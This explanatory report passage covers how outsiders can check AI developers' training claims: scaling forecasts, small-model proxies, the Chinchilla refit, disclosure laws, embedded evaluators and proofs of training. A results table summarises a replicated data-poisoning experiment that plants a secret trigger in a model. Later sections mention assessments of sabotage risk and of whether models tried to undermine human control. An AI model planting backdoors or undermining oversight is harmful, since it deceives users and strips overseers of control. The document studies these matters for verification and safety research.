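To forecast a test score, Magnusson and colleagues add a second formula that converts loss into accuracy along an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays near the level of guessing while the loss is high, rises steeply over a narrow range and then levels off. For an invented test with four options per question, the curve might be

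accuracy = 25 + 70 ÷ (1 + e^(20 × (loss − 2.2)))

| Operations | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 3.60 | 25.0 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.80 | 25.0 |
| 10²¹ | 2.40 | 26.3 |
| 10²³ | 2.20 | 60.0 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.10 | 86.7 |

The loss improves noticeably in all three affordable runs, but the accuracy hardly changes. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 26.3 per cent cannot be distinguished from guessing. Someone who saw only these scores would have no reason to expect 87 per cent from the largest model. On the steep part of the curve, a small error in the predicted loss also causes a large error in the predicted accuracy. If the loss at 10²⁵ operations were 2.15 instead of 2.10, the accuracy would be 76 per cent. The outsiders could not have worked out from these runs where the steep part begins, because all three models scored at about the level of guessing.

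Loss is easier to predict than accuracy because it reflects partial progress. If training raises the probability of the correct answer from 1 to 20 per cent, the loss falls a good deal, but the model still gets the question wrong if it assigns a higher probability to another answer.

Heineman and colleagues measured the difference on real models, using ones with up to about a billion weights to forecast the results of the fully open OLMo 2 model with 13 billion. They forecast the usual score on each test and a form of loss, calculated from the probability of the correct answer and divided by the answer's length. The table gives the error as a percentage of the true value.

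| Test | Error for the score (%) | Error for the loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 38.6 | 5.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 23.6 | 1.0 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 7.6 | 27.8 |
| Average over 30 tests | 2.3 | 0.4 |

The loss was easier to forecast on 73 per cent of the tests, though SQuAD is a clear exception. But a good forecast of the loss on GSM8K gives only the probability that the large model will assign to the correct answers, while the company's claim is about how many problems the model will solve.

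Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, looked for an easier outcome that stays closer to the task. Larger models' scores on MATH500, a test of mathematics problems, rose steadily during training, but the scores of a model with a billion weights fluctuated and tended to fall. Koh and colleagues had a frontier model write out its reasoning for each problem, then measured how well the small model predicted that text, emphasizing the parts the frontier model was surest of. Curves based on this measure predicted the scores of models with 13 and 32 billion weights on six tests to within about 1.5 points on average.

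Koh and colleagues needed the large models' own scores at other stages of training to fit those curves, so somebody had to train the large models first. However, they got one curve to work for a model with 7 billion weights trained on a different collection of text, which is closer to what an outsider would need.

### Choosing between training texts

A researcher can choose between two training texts without an exact forecast, as long as the text that does better in small models also does better in large ones. Magnusson and colleagues tested how often this happens. They prepared 25 versions of training text, which differed in their sources and in how strictly programs had filtered the text and removed duplicates, and trained models of 14 sizes on each version, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds. The largest models trained on 100 billion tokens, with all three seeds run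 to completion.

Results from models with 150 million weights correctly predicted which of two training texts was better for the billion-weight models in about 80 per cent of comparisons, using roughly 2 per cent of the computation. The 25 texts form 300 pairs, so about 240 predictions were right, compared with 150 expected by chance. Some of the mistakes were probably unavoidable, because the largest models' scores varied between seeds by a standard deviation of up to 2 points, which can hide the difference between two texts of similar quality.

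Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several model sizes did no better than this simple comparison when given the same amount of computation. In principle they have an advantage because they can predict that one training text will overtake another as models grow. The fitted trends often crossed, but it was hard to tell real crossings from noise.

The success rate also depended on the test. For ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, the researchers could choose well with 100,000 times less computation than the large models took. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost nothing short of the full run helped. Heineman and colleagues explain much of this variation with two quantities:

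signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score, for models trained on different texts

noise = standard deviation ÷ average score, over the last few checkpoints of a run

A test's signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63 per cent of the variation between tests in how often small models chose correctly. In models with a billion weights, the ratio was 21 for ARC-Easy and 1.2 for GSM8K. Models with 150 million weights chose correctly 93 per cent of the time on ARC-Easy and 46 per cent on GSM8K, no better than tossing a coin. Outsiders who find no benefit from worked solutions in a small model should therefore first check whether their test could have detected one.

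Replacing the score with loss raised the success rate on GSM8K from 46 to 77 per cent, but Heineman and colleagues define the success rate using the same measure for both model sizes, so the small models had become better at predicting the large models' loss. Magnusson and colleagues used answer probabilities in the small models to predict ordinary scores in the large ones, which is more useful. This raised the success rate from near chance to about 80 per cent on two programming tests but made little difference on two mathematics tests. One reason may be that models with a billion weights solve hardly any of the mathematics problems, which left little for the small models to predict.

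Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found closer agreement, though they compared losses. They trained models with 40 to 760 million weights on ten texts and measured their losses on six test collections. Ranking the texts by the losses of models with 57 million weights generally gave much the same order as ranking them by the losses of the largest models, which took 175 times as much computation. For models trained with 370 times less computation than the largest, agreement was still high on four collections but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA. On HellaSwag and COPA, the small models' accuracy was no better than chance, but their losses still closely followed those of the large models.

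Khaddaj and colleagues then used small models to select training text that would improve the largest model's results on two tests. The selected text always beat randomly selected text, but the benefit began to shrink when the small model used only a quarter as much computation as the large one. Good agreement between small and large models on ten very different texts evidently does not guarantee that small models will select individual documents equally well.

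### Settings that reverse the result

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, criticise *DataDecide* for training on every text with the same settings, because developers adjust the settings to suit the text they have chosen. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, mattered most. At one ordinary learning rate, small models did better when trained on DCLM, a popular web collection, than on a version of it with more of the repetition removed. A slightly higher learning rate reversed this result.

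An approximation for a single training step shows how this can happen:

improvement ≈ *a* × *r* − *b* × *r*²

Here *r* is the learning rate, *a* measures how well the training text points the weights in the right direction, and *b* measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose *a* is 10 and *b* is 400 for text A, while *a* is 9 and *b* is 200 for text B. At a learning rate of 0.001, text A gives the larger improvement (0.0096, against 0.0088 for B), but at 0.01 text B does (0.07, against 0.06 for A).

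Wang and colleagues compared 23 texts in more than 20,000 training runs. Their large models had up to a billion weights, and they tuned these models' settings separately for each text. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the small models' ordering of the texts and the large model's was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With much lower rates it rose above 0.92. They therefore recommend training small models at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual rate. The single-step formula does not explain why this works, since in the example a tiny rate favours A even though B would do better if each text had its ideal rate. Wang and colleagues rely on their experiments and on a proof for a much simpler kind of model.

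A failed replication at small scale can be hard to interpret. Suppose outsiders train two small models, one on text with worked solutions and one on other text, and find no benefit from the worked solutions. They may have used a learning rate that suits the other text. Trying several rates would help, provided they decide in advance how to combine the results.

### Similarities in how models learn

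Small models may be a good guide when a claim is about how language models learn in general. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, each trained on one of two text collections. Most were transformers, the usual architecture for language models, but some used Mamba or RWKV instead.

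The researchers compared the probabilities these models gave to words with three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to the rest of the sentence. Together these explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions. During training, every model's predictions first resembled word frequencies, then the frequencies of two-word sequences, then those of longer ones. The team trained 18 of the models itself, giving all three architectures the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two of these 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even if their architectures differed.

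This is strong evidence that the broad course of learning transfers, but it comes from averages over ordinary words. A model can predict nearly every word of a solution well and still get the one number that matters wrong. Size also made some difference, since the larger models' predictions moved further from the frequencies of short sequences.

### Ten experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, explicitly set out to do conceptual replications by training models. To save computation, they put ten experiments into a single run. They retrained a fully open OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments changed 3.7 billion, or 1.8 per cent. They compared it with a model trained without the experiments, which started from the same weights and, apart from those changes, was trained on the same text in the same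 order. The run took 15 days on eight H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. They repeated the experiments with models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion weights.

Five of the ten experiments tested earlier findings, and Bordt and Pawelczyk report that all five replications succeeded.

| Earlier finding | Change to the training text | Result |
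|---|---|---|
| Leaked test questions raise scores, but models can forget them | Added questions with their answers, up to 144 times each | Scores rose with repetition; much of the effect of early leaks faded |
| Models can complete passages they never saw word for word | Removed 1,000 passages that the ordinary model had memorised | The model completed 74.4 per cent of them word for word |
| Rare tokens added to a text make it easier to detect that a model trained on it | Added rare, random or improbable tokens to conversations | Rare tokens again worked best |
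| Attackers can plant hidden behaviour by changing 0.1 per cent of the text | Added conversations with a secret trigger | The model often repeated the user's prompt when the trigger appeared |
| Models soon forget much of what they learn from one batch of text | Replaced whole batches at set points | Loss on a batch fell sharply after training on it, then rose again |

The contamination experiment measured how much leaked questions raise a score. Bordt and Pawelczyk took questions from seven tests, kept 10,000 of them out of the training text, added 8,000 four times each, and added others 12, 36 or 144 times. The score was about 1 point too high on questions repeated four times and 19 points too high on those repeated 144 times.

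The larger figure is beyond doubt, but the smaller one, a gap of 1 point, could be chance. The standard error of the difference is roughly 0.75 points for groups of 8,000 and 10,000 questions with about 55 per cent correct answers. The groups may also have differed in difficulty. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect this because, when they added questions only early in training, the effect lasted for questions repeated four times but not for those repeated 12 or 36 times.

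Outsiders also cannot correct a frontier model's score by subtracting these figures. Contamination had a larger effect on larger models, but models also forget more during a longer training run. If a model scores 87 per cent and would have scored 80 without the leak, the leak added 7 points, not 19. Outsiders also do not know how often a question appeared in a closed model's training text. The experiment does establish that a few copies of a question have a very different effect from a hundred.

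Bordt and Pawelczyk call these replications conceptual because they used a newer architecture than the original papers did, which rules out an exact repeat. They kept the procedures as close to the originals as they could and often used the original code and data, so most of the five are direct replications under Desai and colleagues' definitions. The experiment with rare tokens comes closest to a conceptual replication, because the original team added the tokens during fine-tuning and Bordt and Pawelczyk added them during pretraining. The same kind of token worked best both times, so fine-tuning was an adequate substitute for pretraining here, at least for ranking the methods. The contamination experiment was not independent, because Bordt also led the original study.

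The small models are also less of a substitute here than in tests of a company's recipe, because the claim that attackers can plant hidden behaviour in a language model covers models of this size too. A successful experiment therefore confirms part of the claim directly, and only extending it to frontier models requires an assumption about scale.

### Interference between the experiments

Sharing a run saves money only if the experiments leave one another alone. All ten alter the same weights, so the leaked test questions might, for example, have changed how the model responds to the secret trigger. König and colleagues, who include Bordt and Pawelczyk, call such interference a central threat to studies of this kind. A complete check would need a training run for every combination of ten experiments, or 1,024 runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk used a cheaper check:

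1. They took a checkpoint of the ordinary model after 210 billion tokens.
2. They trained it for another 100 steps, replacing about 1 per cent of the text with material from one experiment.
3. They measured the outcomes of all the experiments, including those whose material they had not added.
4. They repeated this for each experiment and once with all the material together.
5. They compared the changes with the ordinary fluctuation of the same measurements over 2,000 steps without any added material.

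The material for each experiment changed that experiment's own outcome but had no detectable effect on the others. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the check on models with 7 and 13 billion weights and again found no interference between the experiments. The check did detect interference when they applied it to ordinary tests, where training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised the score on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

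The check is itself a smaller experiment, using 100 steps in place of 100,000, so it could miss interference that builds up slowly. It does not work for the experiment on memorised passages, which requires never training the model on certain passages, because the checkpoint had already been trained on them. The successful replications offer some reassurance, since interference is unlikely to have reproduced five earlier findings by accident. If a replication had failed, it would have been hard to tell whether the original finding was wrong or another experiment had interfered.

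### Effects that change with size

One of the new experiments in the shared run tested a claim similar to the company's claim about worked solutions. Bordt and Pawelczyk added 500,000 artificial school mathematics problems with solutions, which made up 0.09 per cent of the training text. On new problems that needed five steps, the model with 1.5 billion weights scored 51.5 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for the ordinary model. It even did slightly better than the ordinary model on problems with more steps than any it had trained on.

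The model with 179 million weights did badly even on the easiest problems. Outsiders who could train only that size would have concluded that worked solutions don't help. In the short interference tests, which used larger models, the benefit shrank with size. The same material raised accuracy on the easiest problems by 45 points in the model with 1.5 billion weights, 18 points in the one with 7 billion and 8 points in the one with 13 billion. The larger models could already solve most of these problems, so they had less to gain. No single small model would have revealed this pattern. Harder problems might have left the larger models more room to improve, which is a reason to test several levels of difficulty as well as several sizes.

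### Confirmation from large runs

The main objection to small-scale experiments is that only large runs can confirm that the results transfer. König and colleagues make this point about scaling laws, arguing that anyone who calls a curve a law is already claiming that it continues beyond the models used to fit it. The largest models in *DataDecide* each took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, and Grok 4 took roughly 700,000 times as many.

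Some large runs are available for comparison. The forecasts by Heineman and colleagues and by Koh and colleagues could be checked because the larger OLMo 2 models are fully open. Developers also sometimes publish their own forecasts. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-weight model from models that took a thousand times less computation. Other fully open projects, such as Marin, can add more cases. This is good evidence that forecasts of loss hold for models much larger than those used to make them, as long as the recipe stays the same. But several studies have found that a law fitted on one mixture of training text stops working when the mixture changes, and an outsider who has to guess a company's mixture faces the same problem.

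An accurate forecast also does not confirm the effect of a change. Magnusson and colleagues note that developers usually test their methods by training one large model on the text they have chosen. If a company forecasts that its model with worked solutions will score 87 per cent, and it does, that supports the forecasting method but does not show what the model would have scored without the solutions. Published forecasts may also make forecasting look more reliable than it is, because developers have little reason to announce failed forecasts.

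Measuring the effect at large scale takes at least two large training runs, one with the solutions and one without. Training two models the size of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 would cost about $5.5 million. Outsiders could first train smaller pairs of models, for example with 1, 3 and 7 billion weights, and publish a prediction for the large pair before training it.

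## Documentation and inspection by outsiders

A record of how a company trained a model helps outsiders design and interpret a replication, though it is not itself a test. If they know what was in the training data, they can avoid testing the model on problems it may have memorised. If their result differs from the company's, they need to know how the two experiments differed to explain why.

### Four levels of documentation

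Gundersen sorts studies into four types by what the original team shares, as Desai and colleagues summarise:

- **R1:** a written description only
- **R2:** the description and the code
- **R3:** the description and the data
- **R4:** the description, the code and the data

A dependent reproduction needs R4. An independent reproduction can start from R1 if the description is complete, though having the original data makes it much easier. A conceptual replication needs only enough description to identify the claim and the design. The scheme fits language models imperfectly because it has no category for weights. An open-weight model and a closed model each count as R1 if they have a technical report, although outsiders can do far more with the open-weight model.

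In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues measured how much sharing helps others reproduce AI research. They selected the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight of the 30 because these required new data or special hardware, including the paper on AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go. They tried to reproduce the other 22 without contacting the original authors, spending at most 40 hours on each.

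| What the paper shared | Papers | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (R4) | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (R3) | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team at least partly reproduced 86 per cent of the papers with both code and data, compared with 33 per cent of those with data only. These percentages come from very few papers, none of them about a large language model. The 95 per cent intervals are about 49 to 97 per cent for the first group and 15 to 58 per cent for the second. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 6 per cent of the time. Researchers who share code may also be more careful in general, which would itself make their papers easier to reproduce.

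The standard for "reproduced" was also lenient. A paper counted as reproduced if every experiment the team finished agreed with it. For the five successes with shared code, the team finished between 10 and 86 per cent of the experiments.

The quality of the code mattered less than expected. Papers with incomplete or poorly documented code were often reproducible anyway, presumably because even messy code specifies details that a written description leaves unclear. Poor documentation of data was a more serious problem. In five papers the online dataset did not match the one described, and four papers did not explain how the data was divided into training and test sets. The team failed to reproduce any of these.

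Some of what a replicator needs is not written down. Desai and colleagues describe a study by Collberg and Proebsting, who tried to run the code from 601 papers on computer systems. They succeeded for 32 per cent when they had little time and no help from the authors, 48 per cent when they had plenty of time, and 54 per cent when they could also ask the authors. According to Gundersen and colleagues, Edward Raff succeeded with 63.5 per cent of machine learning papers overall and 84 per cent when he contacted the authors.

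### Errors in the Chinchilla scaling law

Even a small part of a record can be enough to find a mistake. For the Chinchilla study of the best balance between model size and training text, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models. They used three methods and concluded each time that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. The third method fitted a formula for the loss:

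loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Other researchers used the constants from this fit in their own work, but DeepMind had not published the measurements used to calculate them.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered many of the measurements from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each point on the chart stood for one model, and its position gave the model's size and the computation used, while its colour gave the loss. DeepMind had saved the chart as a vector graphic, so the file contained every point's coordinates and colour as numbers. The team converted these into 245 measurements, with the losses accurate to about 0.01, then left out five outliers and refitted the formula.

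| | *E* | *A* | *α* | *B* | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original constants did not fit the recovered data, and they contradicted the rest of the study. They implied that a developer should train on about 70 tokens per weight, but DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model on 20, in line with its first two methods. The new constants also give about 20. The original margins of error were also suspiciously narrow. DeepMind reported that the best model size grows in proportion to computation raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would have required about 600,000 training runs.

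They found two causes, the first of which was rounding. The paper gave *β* as 0.28, but a comment in its source file, which anyone could download, gave 0.2849. Because *β* is an exponent, this small difference makes the last term of the formula about 13 per cent too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Using the unrounded constants removed most, but not all, of the misfit.

Outsiders could show that the fit was wrong, but it took someone with the original code to explain why. After the first version of the reanalysis appeared, Borgeaud, one of the original paper's lead authors, confirmed that their program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. This made the fitting procedure stop before it had found the best constants. The program also stopped early each time it refitted the formula to estimate the margins of error, which made them too narrow.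 Besiroglu and colleagues added this explanation to their paper.

This check reproduced only the final stage of the study, since nobody trained the 400 models again. Other teams had already supported the main conclusion with their own training runs, but those runs could not have exposed the faulty constants, because different models and different text would have given somewhat different constants anyway. Desai and colleagues rank this type of check low, but for this error it was more useful than the types they rank above it.

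*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) also fitted scaling laws to the recovered data in many ways to see how much the choice of method matters, and criticizes papers on scaling laws for often releasing neither models nor code. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the second of the three methods. Agreement with that method is part of the case for the new constants, but the bias is probably small for Chinchilla because the paper mainly covers cases where the two exponents differ more.

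### System cards, full releases and logbooks

Developers of language models publish several kinds of record, which allow very different checks.

A system card is a report that a company publishes with a new model, mostly about its abilities, its risks and the tests the company ran. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is more than 100 pages long but describes the training data in only a few sentences. It lists public web text up to March 2025, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to share it, and data that Anthropic generated. The card also reports that early versions of the model sometimes behaved as if they were in a fictional scenario from one of Anthropic's research papers. Anthropic traced this to transcripts from that research in the training text. Outsiders can confirm that the transcripts were on the web, but they can't check whether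 the transcripts caused the behaviour, because that would take a second training run without them.

The full release of Olmo 3 in November 2025 includes about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, the data for the later stages, the code and many checkpoints. A replicator can search the text for test questions, remove them and train again, or resume from a checkpoint with one thing changed. A search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations, so finding no match is only partial evidence that the model was not trained on a question.

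Outsiders know about the restarts and repairs described earlier because Meta released the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B. According to Meta's paper on the model, the engineers also briefly tried a different method of adjusting the weights, but switched back when progress stalled. The planned settings alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how Meta produced the model.

The table shows what an outsider could check with each record, using the kinds of claim from the mathematics example.

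| Claim | System card | Full release | Logbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished model gets the reported score | Yes, while the company still offers that version | Yes | No |
| The test problems were not in the training text | No | Mostly, by searching the text | No |
| Worked solutions in the training text made the difference | No | Yes, by training with and without them | No |
| Engineers followed the planned recipe throughout | No | Partly, by rerunning stretches between checkpoints | Yes, if the log is complete |
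| A second run would give a similar model | No | Yes, by paying for one | No |

The system card does badly on this list because most of the claims concern training. For a claim about the finished model, it can be the most useful of the three. If it gives the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts and the tools allowed, outsiders can first match the company's setup and then change the design. Michaelov and colleagues mention that Anthropic also publishes part of the hidden instructions its chat product adds to every conversation, which helps with such tests. Most companies do not publish theirs.

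### Transparency scores and disclosure laws

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly project led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 40 in 2025, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. The fall in the average partly reflects new questions and newly included companies, so it does not prove that any one developer became more secretive.

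A high score also doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check much. A company can earn points for describing its data without letting anyone see them, which would still leave it at R1 in Gundersen's scheme.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document how they trained them. Providers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The Act divides the information between two audiences:

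- **For regulators, on request:** the model's design and training method, where the data came from and how the provider selected them, the amount of computation, the training time and the energy used.
- **For the public:** a policy on copyright and a summary of the training content, in a format set by the European Commission.

The public summary is fairly coarse. Providers give the amount of text in very broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They name the main public datasets and, for text they collected from the web themselves, the top 10 per cent of sites by volume. If a website of mathematics problems is on the list, outsiders should avoid testing the model on those problems. Even if the site isn't listed, the model may have seen them, because small sites can be missing from the list and other sites may have copied the problems.

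California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. With each new model, they must publish a report that covers its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law also forbids materially false statements about such risks. It does not require developers to disclose their training data, but another California law, AB 2013, requires a general summary of the datasets, including their sources, their approximate size and whether they contain synthetic data.

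These laws help replicators mainly by requiring companies to put claims in writing. They don't provide the data or the code, so checks that need them are still impossible.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Readers usually have to take a developer's records on trust. A company could leave a dataset off its list on purpose, or it might not know that its training text contained test problems. One remedy is to let outsiders see the originals.

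Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the evaluation group METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, including details of training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. Six METR employees work with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some information.

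The first large product of this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The assessment took roughly half a year of one person's work, which costs very little compared with a training run.

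The conclusion was made public, but METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but must rely on METR's judgement of it.

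Some redactions matter less. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redacted passages and judged that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without improving the public's understanding much.

Inspection can also reveal differences between what a company publishes and what it knows. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR was allowed to read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. The public statement left out how close the estimate was to the threshold of 2, though it was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's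 Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's assignment is the most relevant to checking claims about training. Six of its staff will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine, among other questions, whether training gave models an incentive to undermine human control, which tests of a finished model can't settle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's promise that Apollo will have access to selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records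 of changes that staff made to the training.

OpenAI's terms limit what Apollo's assessors may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

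Transluce has a narrower assignment, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and that Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will report publicly which requests for further access OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

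Critics say OpenAI gives outside assessors too little access. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argues that talking to staff helps inspectors notice what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

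Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing and verification is premature because companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Even an inspector with perfect access needs a definite claim to test. Apollo's assignment partly addresses this problem, since OpenAI has listed four specific claims for Apollo to assess. One is that models have not tried to undermine human control while the company was using them internally.

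Inspection resembles a dependent reproduction without the second run. Inspectors can find out whether the company did what it reported, and for the mathematics claim they could search the training text for the 1,000 test problems. But other researchers cannot check an inspector's conclusion if the evidence stays secret. A second team with the same access could check it, though two teams shown the same selection of documents might be misled in the same way.

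### Proofs of training data

A technical proof would reduce the need to trust either the company or the inspectors. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud set out a method in 2023 for showing that a certain body of text produced a certain set of weights. It builds on earlier work by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, and goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer commits to a seed in a way that stops it from trying many seeds and choosing a convenient one.
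2. It saves checkpoints throughout training. For each checkpoint and each batch of text it records a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. After training, a verifier picks some stretches between checkpoints at random. The developer hands over the text and checkpoints for those stretches, and the hashes show whether it has altered them since.
4. The verifier repeats the training for each chosen stretch and checks that it arrives at the next checkpoint, apart from small differences due to rounding.
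5. The verifier also tests how well the checkpoints predict the text that the developer claims to have used. Models predict text unusually well just after training on it, so a checkpoint that lacks this advantage suggests that the developer did not really use the text.

The last step needs no retraining, so a verifier can apply it widely. The fourth costs more. Suppose a run is divided into 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 50. That takes 5 per cent of the original computation, or about $25 million for a run that cost $500 million. If the developer had lied about 100 of the stretches, the chance of catching at least one would be

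1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5 per cent

If it had lied about only one, the chance would be 5 per cent. The method is therefore much better at exposing a large lie, such as a hidden dataset used throughout training, than at exposing a few test problems added in one place. So few problems might also change the weights so little that the verifier would mistake the effect for rounding.

Choi and colleagues tested their method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on published checkpoints of Pythia models, and it detected all the attacks known from earlier research. There seems to be no public trial at frontier scale. The developer would also have to store the checkpoints. For a model with 405 billion weights, 1,000 checkpoints fill about 5 petabytes, assuming 12 bytes per weight, which includes the running averages that the training program keeps. Storing them is expensive but costs far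 less than the training run.

Rounding is a smaller obstacle than it was. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh proposed a method in which the developer records how it rounded certain borderline numbers, so that a verifier can round them the same way. Using this method, they trained a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights on three types of chip and got identical weights on all three.

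All these methods require the verifier to see some of the training text, which a company may refuse to allow. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a verifier check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the data that went into it. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system for training in 2024. Anyone can check its proofs in a fraction of a second, but producing them took about 15 minutes per training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving the 143,000 steps of a Pythia run would take about four years, even for a network this small.

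For fully open models, anyone can already do a simple version of the check by repeating a stretch of training to test whether the developers used the published text in it. Repeating 10 billion tokens of training for a model with 32 billion weights would cost about $3,000 under the earlier assumptions about chips and prices.

A proof of this kind links a set of weights to a set of files. Someone still has to search those files for test problems, and the proof does not show which part of the text gave the model its skill. It also requires records that the developer must plan for before training starts, so it can't be applied to a model whose developer kept none. For a closed model, users would need separate evidence that the model answering their questions has the weights the verifier checked.
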